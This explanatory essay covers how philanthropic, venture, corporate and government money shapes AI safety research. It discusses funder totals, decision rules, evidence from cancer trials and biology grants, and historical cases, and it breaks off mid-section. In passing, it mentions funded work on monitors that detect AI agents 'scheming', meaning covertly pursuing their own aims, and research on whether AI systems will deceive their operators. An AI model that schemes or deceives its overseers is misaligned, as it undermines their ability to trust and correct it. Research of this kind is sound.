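# How Investors and Donors Shape AI Safety Research

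## Who pays for AI safety work, and on what terms

AI safety work aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they act in ways their makers did not intend. It includes technical research on how to train, inspect and monitor AI models, as well as tests of dangerous abilities, proposals for laws and standards, and courses for newcomers to the field.

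Charitable donors, investors who expect a return, the companies that build AI, and governments all pay for AI safety work. Their money can influence which problems researchers choose, whom an organisation can hire, what it publishes, and whether it still pursues its founders' goals ten years later. For most of the field's history, a few donors paid for most of the work done outside the AI companies. By late 2026, a research group might have shareholders, hold a charitable grant, run its experiments on computers lent by a chip maker, and test models under contract for the company that built them.

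### Origin, instrument and legal form

Payments for AI safety work can differ independently in where the money comes from, what form the payment takes, and what kind of organisation receives it. People who argue about funding often fail to distinguish these.

Philanthropic funding is private money given for a purpose, with no financial return to the giver. It differs from investment only in that investors want their money back with a profit. In AI safety, much philanthropic funding comes from fortunes made in technology companies.

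Payment can take several forms. A grant is money that the recipient neither repays nor exchanges for ownership. A project grant pays for a specified piece of work, while general support lets the recipient decide how to spend the money. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, received $25.6 million of general support over three years from the donor organisation Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of the field's funders by an online grant platform. Equity is a share of ownership in a company. Its buyer gains if the company's value rises and usually gets some say in how managers run the company. Under a paid contract, the payer buys a defined service, such as a test of a new model before its release. Some funders give computing time instead of money. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed computing that it valued at $250 million,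 over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). A laboratory can use such a gift to run large experiments but not to pay salaries. Prizes pay only after a result is achieved. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme, has offered $5–20 million for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security.

The recipient may be a nonprofit, an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation (PBC). A nonprofit has no owners who can take its profits. A PBC is a for-profit company that can sell shares and pay dividends, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The best-known case in this field is Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Hwang and Lund (2025) recount in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that its founders formed it as a benefit corporation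 in 2021 and added a trust, whose independent trustees have a duty to advance the company's purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Some funders of AI safety work make both donations and investments. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, donates tens of millions of dollars a year through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also owns the investment firm Metaplanet, which in November 2026 bought into Sequent, a London company whose software searches for mathematical proofs that a program obeys its safety rules. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, put the round at $2.2 million. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start new organisations, offers nonprofits grants of up to $3 million and companies investments that can reach $5 million or more. A nonprofit's money can also depend on a company's success. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity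 whose wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI.

### Why the nonprofit form reassures donors

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar and economist Henry Hansmann, gives the standard explanation of why nonprofits exist. Hansmann defines a nonprofit by what he called the nondistribution constraint, which bars an organisation from distributing its net earnings to the people who control it, such as its directors, officers or members. A nonprofit can still charge fees, pay its staff reasonable salaries and make a profit, but it has to keep that profit and spend it on its purpose.

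Hansmann argued that such a rule is useful when buyers cannot judge what they are buying. Somebody who gives $50 to feed hungry people in another country never meets them, and could not easily find out whether the food arrived or whether his money increased the amount sent. If an ordinary company offered this service, its owners could deliver less than they promised and keep the savings. The donor knows this, so he is reluctant to give. Hansmann called this contract failure, because no contract the donor could write and enforce would protect him. The nondistribution constraint helps by removing the reward for cheating. A nonprofit's managers could still send less food, but they could not pay themselves the difference as profit.

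AI safety research is unusually hard for donors to check. A donor may pay for a three-year study of whether future AI systems will deceive the people who operate them. The study will produce papers that the donor may lack the training to assess, about systems that may not exist yet, and experts may disagree for years about whether the work was useful.

The rule removes only one motive for doing poor work, though. Managers can still pay themselves generous salaries within the limits of the law or choose research questions that make for pleasant careers, and they may also be bad at the job. Ruling out one kind of dishonesty therefore gives a donor no evidence that the research is good.

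Legal scholars have also disputed how much Hansmann's theory explains. Hansmann applied it to paying customers as well as donors, arguing that patients choose nonprofit hospitals because they cannot evaluate the care. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected that contract failure is a problem for donors, not customers, and that nonprofits serving their own customers exist for other reasons. Hwang and Lund point out that foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture maker IKEA, whose products customers can judge without legal protection. Even in higher education, one of Hansmann's own examples, families can now consult detailed rankings. Hwang and Lund propose that a sincere and specific purpose can serve part of the role that shareholders play in other companies. It gives managers a goal, motivates employees to pursue it, and provides a standard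 to which staff and customers can hold the organisation.

These objections count against contract failure as a general theory of nonprofits, but not against its application to donors, who matter most for AI safety research. But when an AI company pays an outside group to test its model, the customer is an expert who can judge the work. The public and the regulators who later rely on the result cannot judge it, and they are not party to the contract.

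### How a venture fund works

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for equity. They profit only if somebody later buys that equity for more than they paid. Most of the money passes through venture funds, which professional investors raise from outsiders, typically pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, who commit it for about ten years. The fund's managers buy stakes in companies in the first few years, then have to turn those stakes back into cash in the remaining years by selling each company to a larger one or listing its shares on a stock exchange. The managers usually take a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund and about a fifth of the profits.

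Most of the individual bets lose money. Levine (2020), in *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think*, cited figures from the investment firm Correlation Ventures: 65% of investment rounds failed to return the money that went in, and only 4% returned more than ten times as much. (A round is one occasion on which a company sells new shares, so a company may go through several.)

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies, and its outside investors hope to triple their money in ten years, which is about 12% a year. If 65 of the companies return nothing and 31 return three times the fund's stake on average, the fund has $93 million. The remaining four must bring in $207 million to reach the target, more than fifty times what the fund invested in each. It is harsh to assume that all 65 losing companies return nothing, and real funds also charge fees, but the fund would still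 depend on a few very large successes. Its manager therefore has to consider how large each start-up could become if all went well. A company that would very probably double its investors' money and then stop growing is a poor fit for the fund, however useful its product.

The deadline for returning investors' money also matters. A fund that bought shares in 2026 will want cash for them by the mid-2030s, whether or not that suits the company. Someone investing his own money has no outsiders to repay, so he can wait longer or accept a lower return for a purpose he cares about. That is one reason to ask whose money an investment firm manages before assuming it will behave like a venture fund.

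### The three parts of independence

Writers on research funding often call an organisation independent without saying what kind of independence they mean. The word can refer to freedom to choose the research question, conduct the work, or publish the result, and an organisation can have one of these freedoms without the others.

The freedom that project money most often limits is the choice of research question. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, runs a pooled grant programme called the AI Safety Fund. It invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, and then gave a little over $5 million to 11 recipients. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, a testing organisation, among them for work on monitors that detect "scheming" (an AI agent's covert pursuit of its own aims)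 without looking inside the model. Apollo may have wanted to do exactly this, but an applicant with an idea outside the four topics had no reason to apply. Donors can narrow the choice in the same way. The donor Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warns against slotting grantees into the funder's own plan "almost like subcontractors".

Researchers' freedom to do their work depends partly on whether their funding continues. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements by him that it found contrary to its values. Wentworth had already received one payment, but the fund announced that its donors would not pay the rest. A funder who can stop paying halfway has some power over whether a project continues, and may use it for reasons that have little to do with the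 research.

Funders can require researchers to publish their work, although the usual fear is that they will suppress unwelcome results. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, requires recipients in its 2026 programme on AI for science and safety to release everything they produce as open source. This assures them that they can publish, an assurance that many researchers under contract to a company lack. However, the programme paid only for work on a short list of subjects, and recipients cannot withhold a tool that turns out to be dangerous.

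Some funders try to protect their own independence. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts no funding from governments, the major AI companies or those companies' employees. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in companies its AI policy grants might affect.

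### What donors give

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. The increase seems to have exceeded its own plans, since its chief executive wrote in a March letter that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026.

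A few very large grants account for much of the rise. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

The table sets out the estimates in Manifund's bulletin as of November 1, 2026. Many of them are best guesses from public statements.

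| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also makes investments | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | no figure | $100M |
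| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and several smaller funders | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | almost nothing | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The German technology investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10M |
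| Manifund | Donors who use its platform | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | Donations, and a seed grant from its predecessor | $1.2M | $4M |

The right-hand column adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the total for 2025. Some entries are more reliable than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes each of its grants. The OpenAI Foundation announced in June that it was completing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview's $200 million was a target in recruitment material that Longview has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is the maximum for all its causes, including animal welfare.

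The total for Coefficient's AI safety funding in 2025 depends on what is counted. The $409 million in the table combines $324 million from its public list of AI grants with $85 million from a separate fund for catastrophic risks. Coefficient's own count for three areas of work is $351 million. The chief executive's letter gives $157 million for technical research alone, up from $46 million in 2024. The letter also reports over $1 billion of giving in 2025, but that covers every cause Coefficient supports, including malaria and farm animals, and is separate from the billion it expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

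### What investors, companies and governments pay

The available totals for venture capital are less reliable. New Market Pitch, which sells market reports, reports in *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* that investment rose from about $369 million in 20 deals in 2024 to $626 million in 25 deals in 2025. On these figures, investors put more into "AI safety" in 2025 than all the donors in the table combined, but the firm defines the term very broadly. The two largest rounds it mentions were $150 million each. One went to Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models and which most donors would recognise as a safety company. The other went to LMArena, which runs a website where people vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. The same firm's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* counts $817 million in 33 deals over the five quarters to March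 2026, with more than half going to five companies.

Most of the companies in that market sell security and control products to businesses that use AI. Dante Security, a recent and fairly typical example, raised $10 million to trace the AI agents at work inside a company and assign each one a human owner. The venture firm NFX led the round (Dina, 2026, *Dante Security exits stealth with $10M to make AI agents accountable*). Whether this counts as AI safety work depends on the definition. It clearly helps customers avoid harm from AI, but it is quite different from the research on future, more capable systems that takes up much of the donors' money.

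AI companies and their suppliers also fund outside research. Apart from NVIDIA's gift of computing, the amounts they disclose are small compared with the donors'. The Frontier Model Forum's fund began in 2023 with a little over $10 million and now seems to be winding down. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, announced a $5 million fund in September 2026. The fund will not support start-ups that also sell training data.

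Government funding does not fit into a yearly table because governments tend to announce totals for several years, which often cover the staff of public institutes as well as grants to outsiders. In 2023, the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and its research agency ARIA has a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its own institute. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million for a year of work on understanding and controlling AI models.

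Public and private money often mix in the same programme. The British institute's Alignment Project is a fund of over £27 million for outside research, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the donors in the table. Its grants therefore combine government, company and charitable money, but nobody has published how much each backer contributed.

### What the totals count twice and leave out

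Some dollars appear in more than one row of the table, mainly because of regranting, in which a funder gives a budget to other people who then decide on the grants. Coefficient gives to BlueDot, which gives to individuals changing careers. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The old Long-Term Future Fund is spending most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, and used some of the rest to start its successor. Manifund thinks this double counting hardly affects the overall picture, and a rough check supports that view. Removing BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund from the table would lower the expected 2026 total by $23 million, a little over 1%.

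Timing distorts the figures more, because commitments are promises to pay and the largest are spread over several years. Epoch AI's $68 million is meant to last for three years, so a good part of what Coefficient commits in 2026 will pay for work in 2027 and later. According to a press report that Manifund cites, the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes by late September 2026 and had paid out nearly $200 million in grants. Organisations' spending would be a better measure of how much research is going on now, but there is no comparable list of it.

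Published lists omit some grants. As of November 2026, Coefficient's public database did not include its $160 million grant for Resolution, the largest it had made for AI safety. The totals also omit university research on subjects such as the reliability of machine learning, which professors fund from general science budgets and may not label as AI safety.

The most important omission is probably the safety teams inside the AI companies. These teams train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and do a large share of the field's published research. The companies fund them from revenue and investors' money. They do not normally report the cost separately, and doing so would be hard because the same engineer may make a model both safer and more useful in the same week. Coefficient's chief executive has complained that people he would like to hire could earn millions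 of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. A hypothetical team of 100 researchers at $2 million each would cost $200 million a year, excluding computing, which is as much as Longview's target for 2026.

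## Which projects investors choose and which donors choose

Investors and donors both receive more proposals than they can fund, and none is certain to work. Both therefore ask how likely a project is to succeed and how large the benefit would be. An investor also has to ask how much of that benefit customers will pay for, and how soon. A donor expects no income but has to ask whether the project would go ahead anyway, since funding it would then achieve nothing.

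### Two decision rules

Two terms make the difference precise. Appropriability is the share of a project's benefit that its owner can turn into income. Additionality is the share that would not have happened without this particular funder. In simplified form, the two rules are:

- An investor funds a project if probability × benefit × appropriability, discounted for delay, exceeds the cost.
- A donor ranks projects by probability × benefit × additionality per dollar of cost.

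The investor discounts for delay by dividing the expected income by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly return he demands and t is the number of years he must wait. At a rate of 20%, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth about 16 cents today. Real investors apply further tests. For example, a venture fund may turn down a project that satisfies this rule but could never grow very large.

Appropriability is usually low, even for inventions with strong legal protection. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) cites estimates that drug companies capture only 2–20% of the social value of their innovations. Appropriability can also be zero, as in the paper's example of a trial to test whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. The result might save many lives, but no company would fund the trial, because anyone who heard the result could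 follow the exercise pattern without paying.

Much AI safety research resembles the exercise trial. In an Effective Altruism Forum post on whether new AI projects should be companies, Carol and coauthors point out that a company earns money only from goods it can withhold from people who do not pay, and only if the users can afford them. A company cannot withhold a published method for detecting deception in AI models. Protection from a disaster twenty years from now mostly cannot be sold to the people it would help, since many of them are children or not yet born.

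Some donors use a rule close to the one above. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview by Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, Cari Tuna explains that Coefficient Giving looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable. Importance corresponds to the size of the benefit and tractability to the probability of success. Neglectedness is only a rough guide to additionality, since a crowded field can contain a good project that nobody else will fund. Tuna also notes that a problem may be neglected because it is too hard to make progress on.

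### A worked example

Suppose two projects each cost $5 million. One would build a tool that monitors AI agents as they work and warns their owners when something goes wrong. The other would fund alignment theory, which is basic research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Monitoring tool | Alignment theory |
|---|---|---|
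| Chance of success | 10% | 2% |
| Benefit if it succeeds | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Appropriability | 0.1 | 0 |
| Additionality | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Investor's expected income | $10 million | nothing |
| Worth today if it arrives in 3 years | $5.8 million | nothing |
| Worth today if it arrives in 10 years | $1.6 million | nothing |
| Donor's expected benefit per dollar | 4 | 18 |

The investor funds the tool if it will reach customers in three years, because $5.8 million is more than the $5 million cost. He refuses if it will take ten years. The break-even point is about three years and ten months. He never funds the theory, however large its benefit, because his calculation multiplies that benefit by zero.

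The donor much prefers the theory because of its higher additionality. The tool and the theory have the same expected benefit, since 10% of $1 billion and 2% of $5 billion are both $100 million. But somebody else will probably pay for the tool, so the donor's money would add only $20 million of its benefit, compared with $90 million of the theory's.

Additionality therefore depends partly on what investors decide. If the tool would take ten years, no investor following the rule would fund it, and its additionality might rise from 0.2 to 0.9. It would then yield 18 per dollar, the same as the theory. A donor who assumes that private investors will fund anything with paying customers would overlook it. The projects that need donors include products that would sell but take too long to build, as well as research that nobody could sell.

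### Judgement in place of a price

The donor's preference for the theory depends heavily on the $5 billion benefit, which he cannot observe. If he has overestimated it tenfold, the theory yields only 1.8 per dollar and the monitoring tool was the better choice. The ranking reverses once the overestimate exceeds a factor of 4.5. Errors of that size are easy to make in this field, where informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by much more. If he overestimated the benefits of both projects tenfold, the theory would still rank first, but he might have done more good by spending the money on malaria.

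An investor can be just as wrong at the start, because the tool's $10 million of expected income is also a guess until it has customers. But customers later correct the guess. If they do not buy the tool, the company runs out of money, and nobody has to decide whether its research was good. The donor has to make that decision himself, relying on his own judgement where the investor can rely on price. According to Carol, organisations that live on donations typically go three to twelve months between rounds of fundraising, and then depend on a grantmaker's long chain of reasoning about what would help, while a company can learn within days whether users like what it made.

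Prices are a poor guide to the rest of the benefit, though. In the example, sales would show whether the tool was worth $100 million to its buyers, but not whether it was worth the other $900 million to people who pay nothing. Carol accepts that companies can make money while harming the world, and treats revenue only as a useful proxy. A start-up also goes through a period without revenue, often several years long, when it survives on its investors' confidence, much as a nonprofit survives on its donors'.

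Tuna's answer is to employ expert grantmakers, trust their judgement, and accept many failed grants in order to find a few major successes. She mentions science grants that stalled as well as early support for David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins with AI. Waiting for better evidence can also be a mistake. Coefficient identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but acted slowly, partly because it wanted more data, and Tuna regrets the delay. With this approach, though, a donor who takes good risks and a donor with bad judgement will both have a long list of failed grants, and it can take decades and at least one undeniable success to tell them apart.

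### Slow projects and impatient money

Cancer research is unusually useful for measuring how delay affects investors. To sell a new cancer drug in the United States, a company usually has to show in a clinical trial that it helps patients live longer. The longer patients would survive without the drug, the longer this takes. Budish and colleagues compare two trials of prostate cancer treatments that both reported results in 2011. A biotechnology company paid for a 3-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in patients with early, localised cancer.

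Delay also shortens the time a drug is sold under patent. A patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies normally file before trials begin, so an 18-year trial leaves only two years of protected sales. Budish and colleagues compare the company's monopoly period with the drug's whole useful life, discounting later years in both. If the company is as patient as society, the ratio of the first to the second is 1 − δ^(T − t), where T is the length of the patent, t is the delay before sales begin, and δ is the weight given to each year relative to the one before. With an illustrative δ of 0.95, the ratio is 58% for the 3-year trial and 10% for the 18-year trial. If managers were less patient than society, both figures would be lower, and the second would fall by more.

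Even a government that cared only about patients would prefer quick results, so a shortage of slow trials does not by itself prove that anything has gone wrong. But in the model, a company's incentive to run a trial shrinks faster with delay than the trial's value to society does.

To test this, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients with metastatic cancer, about 10% of whom survive for five years, compared with about 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long. Only around 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the sample, a 10-percentage-point higher survival rate was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

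Blood cancers help rule out the possibility that early cancers get fewer trials because they are harder to treat or because patients want drugs for them less. For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators accept changes in blood cells as evidence that a drug works, so researchers do not have to wait for patients to die. Among these cancers, Budish and colleagues found no shortage of trials for patients with better prospects. Survival followed the same pattern. According to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), survival between 1973 and 2003 improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while gains against other cancers were concentrated among the deadliest.

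That comparison shows that delay discourages research, but it doesn't show that companies are more sensitive to delay than other funders. To test this, Budish and colleagues separated the trials by sponsor. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer private ones. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all were public. They also found that all six drugs regulators had approved for preventing cancer had relied either on publicly funded trials or on an outcome that could be measured sooner than the occurrence of cancer.

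Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays. They value this loss at $89 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. The estimate covers all the harm from slow trials, including the part that would remain if companies were as patient as governments.

*Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, in Applied Clinical Trials, objects that the registry is a non-random subset of the trials in a larger American database. About half of the trials also lack information on who sponsored them. These gaps make the total numbers of public and private trials unreliable, but they would undermine the comparison between funders only if private trials of slow-moving cancers were especially likely to be missing. That is possible, but nobody seems to have shown it.

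It is unclear how far the cancer results apply to AI safety. No regulator makes the seller of a monitoring tool prove over many years that it prevents disasters, and software companies generally depend less on patents than drug companies do. A simple tool can reach customers within months. Alignment theory takes longer because the AI systems it concerns may not exist yet, so nobody can show a buyer that it works. The closest equivalent to a blood count would be a test on current models that reliably predicted how more powerful ones would behave. With such a test, researchers might sell safety methods much earlier. But doctors had good reason to believe that blood counts tracked survival, and a safety test without similar support might only attract funding for ways to pass it.

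The patient funder in this study was a government, and private donors may be less patient. A donor who expects dangerous AI within five years will give little weight to a research programme that needs ten years, perhaps less than an investor would.

Venture capitalists are particularly impatient private investors. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, a review of research on the industry, Lerner and Nanda (2020) argue that only a narrow band of innovations meets venture capitalists' requirements. Software fits well because a small team can build a first version cheaply and quickly find out whether anyone wants it. New materials and energy technologies fit badly because a company may have to spend years and a great deal of money before it knows whether the product works. Lerner and Nanda also worry that a small number of investors control much of the capital and therefore shape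 which technologies receive it.

Venture investors may still fund some AI safety work, such as monitoring tools, which are software that a customer can try in an afternoon. Security and control products already dominate the market for safety companies, as one would expect from Lerner and Nanda's argument. However, their evidence concerns where funds put their money, so it cannot show how many sound safety businesses investors turned away.

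### Patience also depends on the terms

Funders who don't need a financial return can still set short deadlines. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and it earned him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. Capecchi later wrote that his funding would have stopped if he had not produced strong data before the grant ended.

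Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) use this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a comparison of two ways of funding biologists. The standard NIH grant funds a specified project for three to five years, and reviewers are unforgiving of failure when a scientist applies for more funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large nonprofit, selects scientists instead of projects. It appoints them for about five years, usually renews them at least once, lets them change direction, and funds them for two more years if it decides to drop them.

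Manso had earlier given a theoretical reason why such terms might matter. A researcher can use a method he knows will produce something, or try one that will probably fail but might lead to a breakthrough. If his funder will judge him after two years, the familiar method is safer. He has a reason to explore only if the funder tolerates early failure and rewards later success. The Institute seems to work this way. Scientists' recent publications had no detectable effect on whether it kept them at their first review, but had a clear effect at their second.

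Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere. They excluded people with no reasonable match in the other group, gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees, and compared how each scientist's output changed over time.

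On the preferred estimates, appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. Appointees also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less, relative to other work of the same year, than any of their earlier papers. Their research moved further from their earlier topics. The difference in output appeared only four or five years after appointment, so a funder who checked after three years would have concluded that the more generous terms had no effect.

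The Institute did not appoint scientists at random, and the committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something bold. The Institute also gave its scientists a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists who depended on the NIH. Still, they had more failures as well as more successes, which would be strange if the committee had merely picked rising stars, so the terms of the funding probably had some effect.

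Neither funder in the study wanted a financial return, so for AI safety it is evidence about how to design grants, not about how donors differ from investors. Investors also differ in patience. Azoulay and colleagues cite work by Tian and Wang, who found that start-ups were more innovative when their venture investors were more tolerant of failure. A donor who can cancel a grant halfway, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did with John Wentworth's, gives researchers less protection than the Institute's two-year notice does. But the Institute was choosing among people who had already done several years of excellent independent work. Many applicants for AI safety grants are newcomers, and five years of freedom may work less well for them. Citations are also a doubtful measure of success in AI safety, because many researchers can build on an idea that makes no AI system safer.

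### Who controls the work and its results

University researchers who lose public money often look for private money, and this can change what they produce. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when the American government suddenly cut funding for narrow fields of research. They linked 2001–2017 payroll and grant records from 22 universities to patents, publications and tax data. They found 61 programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered, and compared about 1,300 people who had depended on those programmes with about 16,700 people in fields without such cuts.

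After a cut, affected researchers' federal funding fell by 28% but their total funding by only 14%. In fields that received any private money, it rose by 29%. The researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the loss was concentrated in basic research and in papers that other scientists would have cited heavily. Their chance of obtaining a patent in a given year roughly doubled, from only 0.23%. The additional patents tended to be cited less and to be useful in fewer fields.

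Babina and colleagues think contracts explain much of this. A federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish their results or build a business on them, while a company that sponsors university research typically asks for broad rights to the results. In more than 40% of cases where a private firm owned a researcher's patent, that firm had funded the research. If funders and owners had matched by chance, the figure would have been 1.6%.

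Researchers who lost federal money became about 80% less likely to found a high-technology start-up, which runs against the idea that public grants and private enterprise compete. The effect was strongest among graduate students and recent PhDs, who were the most likely to become founders. When a sponsor owns the results, the scientist has less to start a company with. Investors may therefore depend on earlier funders who asked for nothing back. Something similar has happened in AI safety. Carol notes that Apollo Research and Elicit, which makes AI tools for researchers, began as nonprofits and later created companies.

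These findings are only indirect evidence that commercial money will make AI safety research more secretive. Babina and colleagues counted nonprofits as private funders alongside corporations, so they did not compare investors with donors. Their publication data cover only biomedical journals. The researchers they studied also had less money in total, which alone could explain some of the drop in papers. And an AI safety researcher who loses a grant may well take a job at an AI company instead of a sponsorship contract. The openness of his work would then depend on whether the company lets him publish, which can't be determined from patent records.

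Control over research can matter even when a company captures all of its financial benefit. *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models when an idea should move from a university to a firm. In the model, an idea has to pass through several stages of research before it becomes a product. University scientists choose their own questions, and some will choose questions that don't lead to the product. A firm can tell its scientists to work on the ones that do, but it has to pay them more because they value their freedom.

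An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose an idea needs two more stages and the finished product would be worth $100 million. A university team costs $1 million per stage and has a 10% chance of completing each one. A firm's team costs $3 million per stage and has a 20% chance, because it always stays on the project. Using the firm's team therefore adds 10 percentage points to the chance of completing a stage for an extra $2 million, which is worthwhile only if completing that stage is worth more than $20 million.

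Completing the last stage is worth $100 million. The firm's expected gain from attempting it is 20% of $100 million minus $3 million, or $17 million, compared with $9 million at the university, so this stage belongs in the firm. Completing the stage before is worth only that $17 million, because it only provides the chance to attempt the last one. At that stage, the expected gain is $700,000 at the university and $400,000 at the firm. The idea should therefore stay at the university for one more stage, even though a firm could already make a profit from it, because the firm's greater focus isn't yet worth its extra cost.

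Applied to AI safety, the model suggests that scientists should be free to follow their own ideas in early alignment research, and that firms should take over once the remaining work is mostly building and testing. This is a reason to fund early research through universities or similar institutions even if firms could capture much of the research's value. However, the model assumes a known product at the end of a known sequence of stages, and much of alignment theory has neither. Researchers disagree about which problems need solving, and the result might be something nobody can sell, such as a warning that a certain way of building AI is unsafe.

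The model also assumes that university scientists control their own work, but Azoulay and colleagues point out that this control depends on the details of their grants. A nonprofit laboratory whose director assigns every project has the focus of a firm, even if all its money comes from donors. An AI company that lets a few senior researchers choose their own questions offers some of the freedom of a university. It may also give them access to powerful models and a lot of computing power, which for some kinds of safety research could matter more than the freedom they give up.

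## How a funder's values become a field's research agenda: three historical cases

A field with one dominant funder often ends up studying what that funder cares about. This happens even though foundations and government agencies rarely order scientists to work on a particular problem, as a company can, and most researchers who live on grants would say they choose their own topics. Historians have looked closely at three American cases: the Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology, military spending on physics and oceanography after the Second World War, and the Olin Foundation's support for the economic analysis of law.

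### From values to agenda

A funder's value system is its set of views on what matters morally, which risks are likely and what kind of evidence counts. Those views can become a research agenda in five steps, illustrated here with an invented example.

Suppose the trustees of a foundation believe that infections cause most dementia. They first choose the problem by advertising grants for research on infection and the brain. They give the work a name, perhaps "neuroinfection", so that universities can create posts in it and virologists and neurologists can see themselves as colleagues. They choose people, favouring scientists who already find the idea plausible, and pay to train those scientists' students. They buy research tools, such as a bank of frozen brain tissue screened for viruses, which makes later studies of infection cheaper but does little for studies of diet. Finally, other researchers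 notice who wins grants and adjust their own proposals.

Nobody in this story gives an order, and each researcher could truthfully say he followed his own judgement. The trustees may also be right about dementia, in which case patients benefit. The process can also fail, because a scientist who wants the money may describe his old research in the foundation's new vocabulary without changing it.

There is little evidence on how often funders succeed in steering a field's research. In *Governing Science*, a review of science policy research, Gläser and Laudel concluded that researchers still knew little about how the governance of science affects the content of knowledge. The best measurements address the narrower question of how much money it takes to get an established scientist to change topics.

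### The price of a new topic

The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own projects. It also issues calls for research on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each. The topics come partly from Congress, whose members respond to lobbying on behalf of particular diseases, and partly from NIH staff, who look for what they call "portfolio gaps". *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate what it costs to change a scientist's research direction.

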